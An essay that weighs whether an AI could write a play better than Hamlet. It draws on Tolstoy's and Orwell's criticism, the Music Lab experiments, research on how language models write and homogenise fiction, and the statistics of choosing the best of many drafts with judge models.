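Shakespeare's position as the national poet was not secure until the middle of the eighteenth century. In 1623 Ben Jonson wrote that Shakespeare was "not of an age, but for all time", and publishers had brought out four collected editions of the plays by 1685. But Shakespeare did not dominate the theatre of those years. John Dryden reported in 1668 that companies put on two plays by Beaumont and Fletcher for every one by Shakespeare or Jonson. The diarist Samuel Pepys thought *A Midsummer Night's Dream* the most ridiculous play he had ever seen. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* without the Fool and with a happy ending in which Cordelia marries, and theatres used his version for about 150 years.

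The most famous attack on Shakespeare's reputation came from the novelist Leo Tolstoy. In *Tolstoy on Shakespeare* (1906), he reported that he had read the plays repeatedly over fifty years, in Russian, English and German, and had always felt "repulsion, weariness, and bewilderment". When he reread them all at seventy-five, his bewilderment gave way to certainty that Shakespeare's fame was undeserved. He thought Shakespeare was not even an average author, and he preferred the anonymous older play *King Leir*, in which Cordelia survives. Tolstoy had as much practice, and as much material for comparison, as any critic could need.

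Tolstoy judged a work of art by whether it infects its audience with a feeling that the author sincerely had. He thought its merit also depends on the importance of its subject and the skill of its technique. By importance he largely meant religious importance, which would disqualify him as a critic under Hume's rule against prejudice, but that rule may disqualify everybody to some degree. In *Tolstoy and Shakespeare*, Orwell (1941) held that moral, political or religious loyalties always corrupt aesthetic judgements to some extent.

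Tolstoy attributed the world's admiration for Shakespeare, which he did not share, to an "epidemic suggestion" like the Dutch craze for tulips. He argued that German writers of the late eighteenth century were tired of French drama and wanted a livelier model. Goethe praised Shakespeare, critics and then the public followed, and the fame grew "like a lump of snow". The dates don't fit this account, because Samuel Johnson published his great edition of the plays in 1765, when Goethe was a teenager.

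Orwell, in *Lear, Tolstoy and the Fool*, called Tolstoy's account of the supposed Shakespeare craze guesswork, and said it could not explain why the plays had stayed in print and on the stage before the craze began. He also thought that Tolstoy had ignored the verse, which is Shakespeare's main hold on English speakers. He agreed, though, that *King Lear* was "not a very good play, as a play", and thought that one wicked daughter would have been enough. He also accepted that no argument could prove Shakespeare, or anyone else, a good writer. "Ultimately there is no test of literary merit except survival," he wrote. Forty years after Tolstoy's attack, Shakespeare had survived it, and hardly anybody had read the pamphlet.

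However, the survival of a writer's reputation is a poor answer to Tolstoy. If fame leads to more fame, an undeserved reputation could also last for centuries. To tell whether merit or existing fame explains a lasting reputation, one would have to run history several times and see whether the same writers became the most famous.

### Running history eight times

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, researchers at Columbia University, found a way to do this with pop songs. Their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, describes a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them under 25. Visitors chose songs to play, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

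The site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate groups, called worlds, where people could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Each world had about 700 people and the independent group about 1,400, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues. They ran the experiment twice. The first run had 7,149 participants and showed the songs in random order. The second had 7,192 and, in the eight worlds, listed the songs from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to ignore.

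The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where listeners couldn't copy each other. They measured its unpredictability as the average difference in its share between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 2, 4 and 9 per cent of the downloads in three worlds would have differences of 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, which average 4.7. A song whose success depended only on its quality would score close to zero.

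In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with bigger hits and bigger flops. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second run. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

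This counts against Tolstoy's view that a bad writer became so famous by suggestion alone. It supports a milder version of his theory, in which several playwrights were good enough for such fame and one got it because his popularity snowballed. When Salganik and colleagues measured success by market share, the success of the best songs was the hardest to predict. High quality protected a song from failure, but it didn't determine whether the song would be fairly popular or an enormous hit. Shakespeare may likewise have deserved fame without being certain to become the most famous writer in English.

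The experiments used pop songs rather than plays, ran for 69 and 83 days, and had many visitors who downloaded nothing (more than half). "Quality" meant only what these young people liked when they chose alone, which is not what critics mean by it. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews. *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity rankings shown to participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

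A good work has much longer to recover over centuries, but the extra time helps only if later readers choose for themselves. Hume trusted foreigners and posterity because they were free of local fashions. They would judge the work independently if they had never heard of its author. But most people now first encounter Shakespeare in a classroom, after somebody has told them that he is the greatest writer who ever lived.

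### Does Shakespeare set the standard?

Tolstoy complained that critics had based their theories of drama on Shakespeare's views and then found that his plays satisfied those theories. He concluded that the plays did not deserve their rank. Someone who doubts that AI could surpass Shakespeare can use the same observation to argue that nothing ever will, because critics judge plays by standards drawn from him.

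According to this argument, English speakers learn what a great tragedy is largely from *Hamlet* and *King Lear*. They also learn some of their English from Shakespeare, including "foregone conclusion" and "in my mind's eye", and Orwell thought that an attentive reader would find it hard to go a day without quoting him. Even Windsor's way of avoiding the circularity relies on Shakespeare, because it takes the rules for identifying good critics from works that have lasted, including his. Critics trained in this way will judge a new play partly by how close it comes to his, so a machine would lose marks for departing from him and could only equal him by imitating him perfectly.

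Even if critics use Shakespeare as their standard of literary greatness, another writer could surpass him, depending on what they value in his work. Until 1960 the metre was defined by a metal bar kept near Paris, and many things were longer than the bar. Likewise, if critics have learned from Shakespeare to value vivid characters and rich language, another play could have more of both. He is unbeatable only if critics value likeness to Shakespeare for its own sake, as some probably do without realising it. Hume noticed that people naturally assume the finest thing they know has reached "the pinnacle of perfection", a belief they can hold only until they meet something finer.

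Shakespeare is the best evidence that a writer can overturn an established standard. Many educated critics of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries held that a tragedy should keep to one plot, one place and one day. He broke these rules constantly, and Voltaire wrote that *Hamlet* might be the work of a drunken savage. Critics eventually abandoned the rules and still admired the plays. Hume had already given a reason to do so when he argued that supposed faults "cannot be faults" if they turn out to please.

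Other writers have had to wait for taste to change. Reviewers mocked William Wordsworth, who wrote in 1815 that every great and original author has to create the taste by which readers will enjoy him. Emily Dickinson published about ten of her nearly 1,800 poems, and her first editors tidied up the rhymes and punctuation of the rest. A St Petersburg audience jeered Anton Chekhov's *The Seagull* in 1896, and Tolstoy reportedly told Chekhov that his plays were even worse than Shakespeare's. Wordsworth and Dickinson now rank among the greatest poets, and Chekhov among the greatest playwrights.

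So the sceptical argument doesn't prove that no rival could win. But few critics put any of these three above Shakespeare, and the three are a biased sample, because innovators who never changed anyone's taste are forgotten. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a better play might look like a worse one for decades. A machine might shorten the wait by writing a series of plays, each slightly stranger than the last, until audiences enjoyed what they would once have walked out of. It would then be hard to tell whether audiences had learned to see more or had merely got used to the strangeness. People who still knew and loved the old plays would be best placed to judge.

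### Could a play be too good for people?

Many works are too good for some readers to appreciate at first. A ten-year-old bored by *King Lear* may love it at forty, and Hume observed that people with only a faint sense of beauty can still enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. A play written by an AI might need a lot of explanation. If audiences enjoyed it after a month of explanation, it would be a difficult play and possibly a great one.

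Suppose instead that no amount of explanation helped. On Hume's view, the play would have no beauty for human beings, because beauty is a feeling and nobody would feel it. Other AI systems might rank the play above *Hamlet*, but that would only reflect their taste, and people would have no reason to defer to it.

A new play too large for people to hold in mind could still be better than *Hamlet* by a human standard. It would be fair to call it better if a reader with ordinary human feelings, but enough memory to hold every line in mind, loved *Hamlet* and loved the new play more. Ordinary people would have to take that reader's judgment on trust. A child bored by *King Lear* can grow up and find that the adults were right about it, but nobody will grow into a reader with that much memory without some change to the human brain.

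### What each test would take

The effect on audiences is the quickest to test. A theatre company could assign people at random to the new play or to *Hamlet* and ask them a year later whether they would like to see it again. The delay matters because of Hume's point that showy work soon palls. If 50 per cent said yes to one play and 55 per cent to the other, the company would need about 1,600 people for each play to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is a few nights in a large theatre. The difficulty is finding people who have never heard of *Hamlet*. There are more of them outside the English-speaking world, but in translation Shakespeare would lose much of the language that Orwell thought he depended on. The company would also have to keep the reviews away from them and repeat the test with many separate audiences, or it might only measure a snowball. All this would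 take perhaps two years, and the result would apply to those audiences. (A later section covers the blind readings that researchers have already carried out.)

Critics would take somewhat longer, because the organisers would first have to find good ones by checking whether they notice small faults in older plays. The critics would then have to read the new play several times, see it performed, and agree about it despite their different temperaments. They could not do this blind, because any qualified judge would recognise *Hamlet*. The organisers could still hide that a machine wrote the new play by mixing it with new plays by people. If the critics found out, they might need a sixth quality, courage. Windsor cites an argument by the philosopher Víctor Durà-Vilà that a true judge sometimes needs it to champion a work against the prejudices of the time.

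Survival is the slowest test. In the preface to his edition of Shakespeare, Johnson gave a century as the usual time a work must last to pass it. A play finished this month would reach that age in 2126, and would have to last until about 2450 to be as old as *Hamlet* is now. The test also depends on great plays being scarce. Theatres revive *Hamlet* partly because nobody sends them anything as good. If a machine could send them a play better than *Hamlet* every week, they would have little reason to revive last week's, and all of the machine's plays might disappear within a year.

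## How a language model writes a long work, and where it fails

A language model can write a story in one pass, choosing each word in turn and never going back. With extra software, it can also plan the story first and revise the draft afterwards. Much of the research on AI fiction covers only one-pass writing, so some of the faults researchers found may come from how they used the models.

### From prompt to finished story

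In the simplest case, the user types a request and the model writes the story one token at a time. A story of 5,000 words takes roughly 6,500 tokens, and the model can't change a token once it has written it. If the last scene reveals that the murderer is left-handed, the model can't go back to the first scene and have him pour the wine with his left hand.

Raising a setting called the temperature makes the program pick unlikely tokens more often. This produces stranger wording but not better plots, because a good twist can be written entirely in ordinary words.

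Language models look ahead a little. *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, by the literary scholar Katherine Elkins (2026), describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model's internal activity as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a line, it had already identified possible rhyming words for the end, and it then wrote the line to end on one of them. When the researchers suppressed or replaced the planned word, the model wrote a different line that ended on the new word.

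That horizon is a line or two. *Hamlet* has about 4,000 lines, and writing the first act with the last scene's poisoned sword in mind requires planning much further ahead. The experiment doesn't show whether models can do this, because a couplet doesn't require it.

An outline lets a language model plan further ahead. The program asks the model for a premise, then a list of chapters, then a list of scenes, and finally has it write the scenes one at a time. The outline stays in the model's context throughout, so it can affect the choice of every later word. Once the model has written "Laertes poisons his sword" in the outline, it no longer has to keep the idea in its internal calculations for four acts.

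Revision lets a model change choices that were final while it was writing the draft. The program gives the finished draft back to the model and prompts it to identify the faults, then to write a new version. A person can supply the criticism instead, and Elkins has had the most success this way. Human novelists also depend on revision. Jane Austen finished a first version of *Pride and Prejudice* in 1797, and the book came out in 1813. But criticism only helps if the model acts on it, and when Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on research papers, the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

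### Three difficulties, in *Pride and Prejudice*

Elkins gives three reasons why long fiction is hard for language models. She explains the first with *Pride and Prejudice*, which illustrates the other two just as well.

A good plot surprises readers as it happens and seems inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet dislikes Mr Darcy from the evening he calls her "tolerable". Anyone who has read a romance knows they will marry, but not what could make them want to. Halfway through, Darcy proposes and Elizabeth refuses him. The next morning he hands her a letter about George Wickham, the charming officer who helped turn her against Darcy. The letter is a shock, even though Austen has been showing for chapters that Wickham is evasive and Darcy is consistent. An author can judge whether this has worked only when the sequence is complete, but a model writing in one pass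 has to get the early chapters right before the later ones exist.

The second difficulty is that early details have to gain new meaning later. Soon after they meet, Wickham tells Elizabeth how badly Darcy has treated him and boasts that he isn't afraid to see him. He then stays away from a ball that Darcy attends. At first this reads as gossip followed by a small disappointment. After the letter, Elizabeth realises that a decent man would not have told such a story to a stranger, and that Wickham was avoiding Darcy after all. Novelists often hide important information like this on purpose. Elkins points out that most writing repeats such information or puts it somewhere prominent, and that models learn mainly from that kind of writing.

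The third difficulty is emotion, which a writer has to shape at several scales at once, from words and sentences to scenes and the whole book. On the day of Darcy's proposal, Elizabeth has learned that he separated her sister from the man she loved, and she is rereading her sister's letters when he walks in, so readers are angry with him before he speaks. His sentences about her inferior family make them angrier, and the quarrel leaves both characters at a low point from which they have to recover in the second half of the novel. The same proposal in the third chapter would have much less force.

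Elkins supports this account mostly with tests of reading. In a 2024 test on novels, models judged 59.8 per cent of claims correctly when a single sentence could settle them, but only 41.6 per cent when the answer depended on the whole book. In a 2026 test, seven leading models answered questions about plot, setting and the passing of time, and none performed steadily beyond 64,000 tokens. This is about 48,000 words, enough for *Hamlet* but not for *Pride and Prejudice*, which has about 120,000. A model that loses track of a novel while reading it will presumably struggle to plant clues when writing one. However, these tests don't measure surprise or emotion, and the models in the 2024 test are now very old.

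A 2024 study that she cites offers some evidence about emotion in writing. It found that language models' stories were "homogeneously positive" and low in tension. When the researchers gave the models explicit guidance about story arcs and turning points, performance improved by more than 40 per cent, which suggests that part of the weakness came from the instructions.

Elkins herself warns against treating such failures as permanent. Years ago, she and her colleague Jon Chun fine-tuned much weaker models on single authors, adjusted their settings and worked with them interactively. They got distinctive voices and surprising jokes, though only for a page or two. Several recent studies instead typed a generic request into a standard chat window. Early results from her laboratory's work on complete novels suggest that one model can write markedly different fiction depending on the prompt and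 the working method. Statements about what a model cannot do, she concludes, may be "claims about elicitation as much as capability". (A later section covers what readers think of models fine-tuned on one author's books.)

### What post-training does to stories

Pretraining exposes a model to thousands of novels. Post-training then rewards it for being a good assistant, which may conflict with writing good fiction. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* that developers train assistants to be honest, answer directly and clear up ambiguity, while fiction needs characters who deceive one another, unreliable narrators and questions that stay open for hundreds of pages.

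An honest assistant can write a part like Iago, who lies to nearly everyone in *Othello*, without lying to the user, so the conflict over honesty is less direct than it sounds. The habit of explaining seems more likely to cause trouble. A helpful answer makes its point clearly and leaves nothing unresolved, and a rater with a few minutes to compare two stories may prefer the one that does the same. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) also cites research showing that raters favour familiar text.

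Raters usually compare individual answers, so nothing in this training penalises a model for giving everybody the same story. The mathematics makes the problem worse. Developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and the best trade-off multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(s/β),

where s is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that 4 per cent of a model's stories are about lighthouses, that these score one point higher than the rest (enough for about 73 per cent of raters to prefer them), and that β is 0.25. The multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the share of lighthouse stories rises from 4 per cent to 69 per cent.

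Those numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have happened. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models, using bare requests such as "Write a story". More than half the stories featured a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in recent novels.

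One of the four models, OLMo, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text. They appeared in only about 4 per cent of the 78,958 stories used in post-training, though the share was higher in the later stages and reached 10.9 per cent in the last. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sex, and so towards the few stories that are entirely safe. They haven't tested that explanation, but the result shows that the story a model writes most often need not be the most common one in its training data.

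### Turning novels into plans and back again

Zierstek and colleagues at the company Pageshift Entertainment tried to avoid these habits by training a model specifically to write books. They began with about 6,000 public-domain books. A language model divided each chapter into scenes, summarised each scene in bullet points and scored it for qualities such as pacing and dialogue. It then combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, and those into a plan of the whole book that covered its story arcs, characters and style. It also wrote a request that a user might have typed to get that book.

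They then trained a second model in the opposite direction. Given the request, it had to predict the plan of the book, the plan of each chapter, and finally the novelist's text. The objective was the same as in pretraining. Machines wrote the plans, which made up about 39 per cent of the training text, but people wrote the prose. Zierstek and colleagues started from a model that had not been through the usual assistant training. It still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems when asked to, which made them suspect that some of that training had leaked in.

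The resulting model is small by current standards, with 14 billion adjustable numbers. The company compared the model's opening chapters with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 360 requests, using seven tests of its own that draw on theories of narrative. One test was whether a character responds to an obstacle. The small model passed more often than GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and more often than Claude on four. Claude did better at keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view. One of the most striking gaps was in whether important questions were still open at the end of the chapter, a test the small model passed 32.2 per cent of the time and each of its rivals less than 8 per cent.

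One would expect that gap if assistant training teaches models to resolve things too soon. But the new model also differed from the others in its training books and its use of plans, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. No human readers took part, and a chapter could pass all seven tests and still be dull. Zierstek and colleagues call language models inadequate judges of creative writing, yet their tests rely on language models to extract information from each chapter before fixed rules decide whether it passes.

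The method has not yet solved the problem of length. Scores for following the plan fell from 73 per cent in the first chapter to 65 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the last one measured. Some information in the user's request was also lost before the detailed plan for the book was written. In long enough runs, the model began to repeat itself and never recovered. The company has good evidence that a small specialised model can write openings with some virtues that larger assistants lack, but it doesn't have a model that reliably writes books.

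### How alike are the results?

A machine would need to write only one play better than *Hamlet*, but it is unlikely to find a very unusual idea if it keeps returning to the same few. Choosing the best of many drafts, a method discussed in the next section, also helps little if the drafts are nearly identical.

The best-known evidence of homogeneity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. Another program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above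 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that this standard was far too easy. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common. The fairer comparison is with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using the original study's data, they found that such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8, against at least 61 per cent of the original study's pairs. The original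 pairs therefore still scored above 0.8 more often, but only by a factor of two or three. The current version of the original paper describes its comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

The two groups also disagree about the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and reported two main kinds of answer, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5 per cent of answers, followed by many less common images. This corrects the claim that there were two main kinds, but the models still look unoriginal. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and without human answers nobody could tell whether the models were less original than people.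 Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In October, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provided the missing comparison between models and people. The researchers took 390 requests in 13 languages from an earlier project, in which about three volunteers had answered each request, and gave them to 23 openly available models. The average similarity was 0.657 between different people's answers, 0.750 between different models' answers, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. They were also about four times as long, which might have affected the result. Cutting all the answers to the same length barely changed the gap in similarity between one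 model's repeated answers and different people's answers, but the researchers did not report this check for the comparison between different models and people.

The claim that models resemble one another more than people do therefore still holds, but the relevant gap is between about 0.75 and 0.66, not between 0.8 and 0.1 as it first appeared. Most of the evidence also comes from short chat answers, such as slogans for phone cases, which leave less room for invention than a novel does.

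### Differences in how stories are built

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison for fiction. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a request that could have led to each. They then gave the requests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it had subplots and how often it jumped in time.

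The researchers removed the questions about style and trained a program to tell human stories from AI ones by their structure alone. Its F1 score, which combines how often its labels were right with how many stories of each kind it caught, was 93.2 out of 100. In a separate test, they edited clichés and overwritten passages out of 278 stories by Google's Gemini, and the program's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so human and AI stories evidently differ in more than their stock phrases.

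| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |

Human authors also jumped around in time more and wrote more revelations that made readers reinterpret earlier scenes. These revelations fit Elkins's account of early details that change their meaning. Human stories were more varied as well. When Russell and colleagues ranked the six versions of each story by how unusual their structure was, the human version came first 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

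A model's story can differ from human stories without being worse. *Hamlet* runs almost entirely in chronological order, and its hero explains himself at length. The comparison also favours the human authors in some ways. Editors had already chosen their stories for publication, and the authors had developed their own ideas, while each model received a summary of someone else's. Shakespeare also borrowed most of his plots, but he had more than one pass to improve them. Still, many critics would see too much explanation and too few subplots as weaknesses, and both match the complaints about assistant training.

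### Limits of the method or of the training?

Word-by-word generation doesn't in itself rule out a great novel. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

A model with the right probabilities could therefore produce any text, including one whose first chapter contains a clue that the last chapter depends on. But those probabilities are hard to compute, because the network would have to choose the early words to suit an ending that doesn't exist yet, with a limited amount of calculation for each token. Outlines and revision spread that work over many more tokens, so Elkins's objection applies much more strongly to one-pass writing than to language models in general.

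Some of the sameness disappears when people prompt the models differently. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had GPT-5 write opening chapters of literary novels. Chapters from a bare request had an average similarity of 0.682. The figure fell to 0.580 when the requests asked for ambitious work and a private plan, and included the biography of an invented author modelled on a real one. Novels that won or were shortlisted for major prizes scored 0.635, but comparing them with the GPT-5 chapters is less fair than comparing the two kinds of request, because Wilkens averaged the novels' scores over whole books, which smooths out differences and probably makes them look more alike than single chapters would. The biographies seem to have provided much of the variety, since chapters that shared one had a similarity of 0.71.

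Repeated names are even easier to fix. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several methods on 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning the most common names made the models overuse different ones. In a better method, the model writes the story with blanks for the names, then suggests several sets of names to fill them. A program counts how often the model has used each name before and chooses a set that avoids the common ones. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3 per cent to 0.4 per cent, with no retraining.

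Ideas are harder to vary than names. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking a model for more original metaphors, such as telling it that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. With the strongest versions, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

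Current training and one-pass writing therefore seem to explain much of the sameness and some of the tidiness. The evidence is weaker on whether models can keep a long book coherent, because the clearest failure comes from a small specialised model that drifted from its own plans. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in these comparisons of fiction, and their makers have since released stronger ones. None of these studies has run the most direct test, which would take one of the new models before and after post-training, give both versions the same software for planning and revision, and have people read the complete novels.

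## Choosing the best of many drafts

A language model whose typical play is dull might still write a great one if it writes enough of them. At an illustrative price of ten dollars per million tokens, a million plays as long as *Hamlet* would cost about $390,000. Reading them would be harder, since someone who spent three hours on each play and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years.

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N drafts, and a judge model, which scores or ranks texts in place of a human reader, picks the one to keep. The method is limited by how well the judge can tell which draft is best.

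### How much selection can gain

Suppose that the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly fits people's heights. Most drafts are close to the mean, and the standard deviation measures how widely they spread around it. On average, the best of a thousand drafts is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9, and the best of a billion 6.1. Each step takes a thousand times as many drafts as the one before and improves the best draft by less.

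Those figures assume a perfect judge. A real judge makes errors, so the top score usually reflects some luck as well as high quality. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The amount by which the chosen draft is expected to exceed the mean quality is then r times what it would be with a perfect judge.

Researchers usually measure something else, which is how often a judge picks the one of two stories that people preferred. If scores and quality are both normally distributed, the two measures are related by

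agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A judge with no ability agrees half the time, and one with r = 0.5 agrees only two-thirds of the time.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write from prompts and vote on the results. The best judge model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73 per cent of the time, which gives an r of about 0.66. The best judges that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78 per cent, or an r of 0.77.

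| Drafts | Perfect judge | Trained judge (r = 0.77) | Untrained judge (r = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| One million | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| One billion | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The untrained judge choosing from a million drafts does no better than a perfect judge choosing from a thousand. That is still a large gain over an average draft if the drafts differ a lot in quality. But models tend to repeat themselves, so the standard deviation may be small, and nobody knows how many standard deviations separate an average draft from *Hamlet*. The bell curve is also a guess. A few drafts could be much better than it predicts, or there could be a limit that no draft exceeds.

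### Why these figures flatter the method

The votes show what Reddit users like in stories that average 550 words. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Given a million tragedies, a judge trained on such votes might choose one for its jokes, even if others were better tragedies. It also would not have been trained to judge a plot that runs for five acts.

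The same researchers tried best-of-N selection on a small scale. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their trained judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. If the judge's r had still been 0.77, its top pick would have been the better story in over 99 per cent of the pairs. But the 46 people who compared each pair chose the top pick only 57 per cent of the time and the other story 41 per cent. The best untrained judge did no better than chance.

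Some of this shortfall may come from the readers, because one person's taste is harder to predict than the votes of a crowd. The judge had also learned from human stories and may have been worse at ranking AI ones. Or perhaps the 64 drafts were so alike that picking the best one would gain little, in which case writing a million more would hardly help.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also found that a judge's overall accuracy can overstate its ability to choose among answers to the same request. The judge scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. The overall figure partly reflected the judge's ability to distinguish requests that every model answered well from those that every model answered badly, which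 doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one request. Its choices achieved 21 per cent of the gain that perfect choices would have brought.

The formula held up well when Landesberg tested five judges on a smaller sample. Each judge's share of the possible gain was close to its correlation within requests. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.27 and achieved 24 per cent. Better questions also help. The original judge had scored both answers the same in two-thirds of the pairs, and when it compared two answers directly, its share of the possible gain rose from 21 to 61 per cent.

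LitBench avoids part of this problem because both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. But different people wrote them, so they probably differ more than two drafts from one model would. In a pilot where one model wrote all four answers, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.70, yet the judge achieved only 2 per cent of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 requests, so the exact figure means little, but of these tests, the pilot is the closest to picking one play from a million written by the same machine.

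### Newer judges

Judges have not clearly improved on those results since. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested openly available judges and some they had trained themselves on LitBench. Agreement ranged from 57 to 70 per cent. These were small models built to judge many kinds of text, so the best new models might do better.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a harder test, using 1,800 pairs of creative texts with no serious errors and similar lengths, so that a judge couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes or choosing the longer text. Trained annotators had scored one text in each pair higher. Untrained judge models agreed with them 53.9 per cent of the time on average, and a common type of trained judge agreed 52.7 per cent of the time, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

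One small judge, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, did far better. It agreed with the annotators on 81.8 per cent of the English pairs, which implies an r of 0.84. Other results are reason not to rely on that figure. Two similar judges scored only 57 and 63 per cent on the same pairs, and Li and colleagues found that a larger one from the same series scored 65 per cent on LitBench. Fein and colleagues had found that reasoning first made their own trained judges worse.

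*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, most of them newer, on 526 pairs from the same collection. The judges agreed with the annotators 51 to 64 per cent of the time. Even 64 per cent agreement gives an r of only 0.43, which would reduce the gain from a million drafts to 2.1 standard deviations. Some judges also changed their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. GPT-5.2 did so in 46 per cent of pairs.

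Training a judge on stories seems to help. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on picking the preferred story from four, where guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66 per cent of the time, and one the researchers trained was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also had people rank 16 drafts for each of about 100 premises. The trained judge's choice ranked below a rival judge's choice in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. For most of the AI stories in the four-story test, models produced the rankings and people then checked them, which may make model judges look better than they are.

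People are not always better judges than AI models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judge models agreed with experts more than paid crowd workers did on three of four qualities of summaries. Both the models and the crowd did badly on the fourth, fluency. But simple programs that read the models' internal activity matched the experts' fluency ratings fairly well, so that activity contained information that the models' scores left out. Judge models might therefore improve considerably without any new understanding of literature.

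### When drafts exploit the judge

The formula assumes that a judge is about as reliable on the strangest drafts as on ordinary ones. Suppose instead that one draft in 100,000 has a feature, such as a solemn closing speech about memory, that makes the judge give it full marks whatever its quality. There would be only a 1 per cent chance of such a draft among a thousand, but a million would include about ten, and the judge would almost certainly choose one of them. For a judge with an r of 0.66, the expected quality of the chosen draft would therefore fall from about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean with ten thousand drafts to close to the mean with a million.

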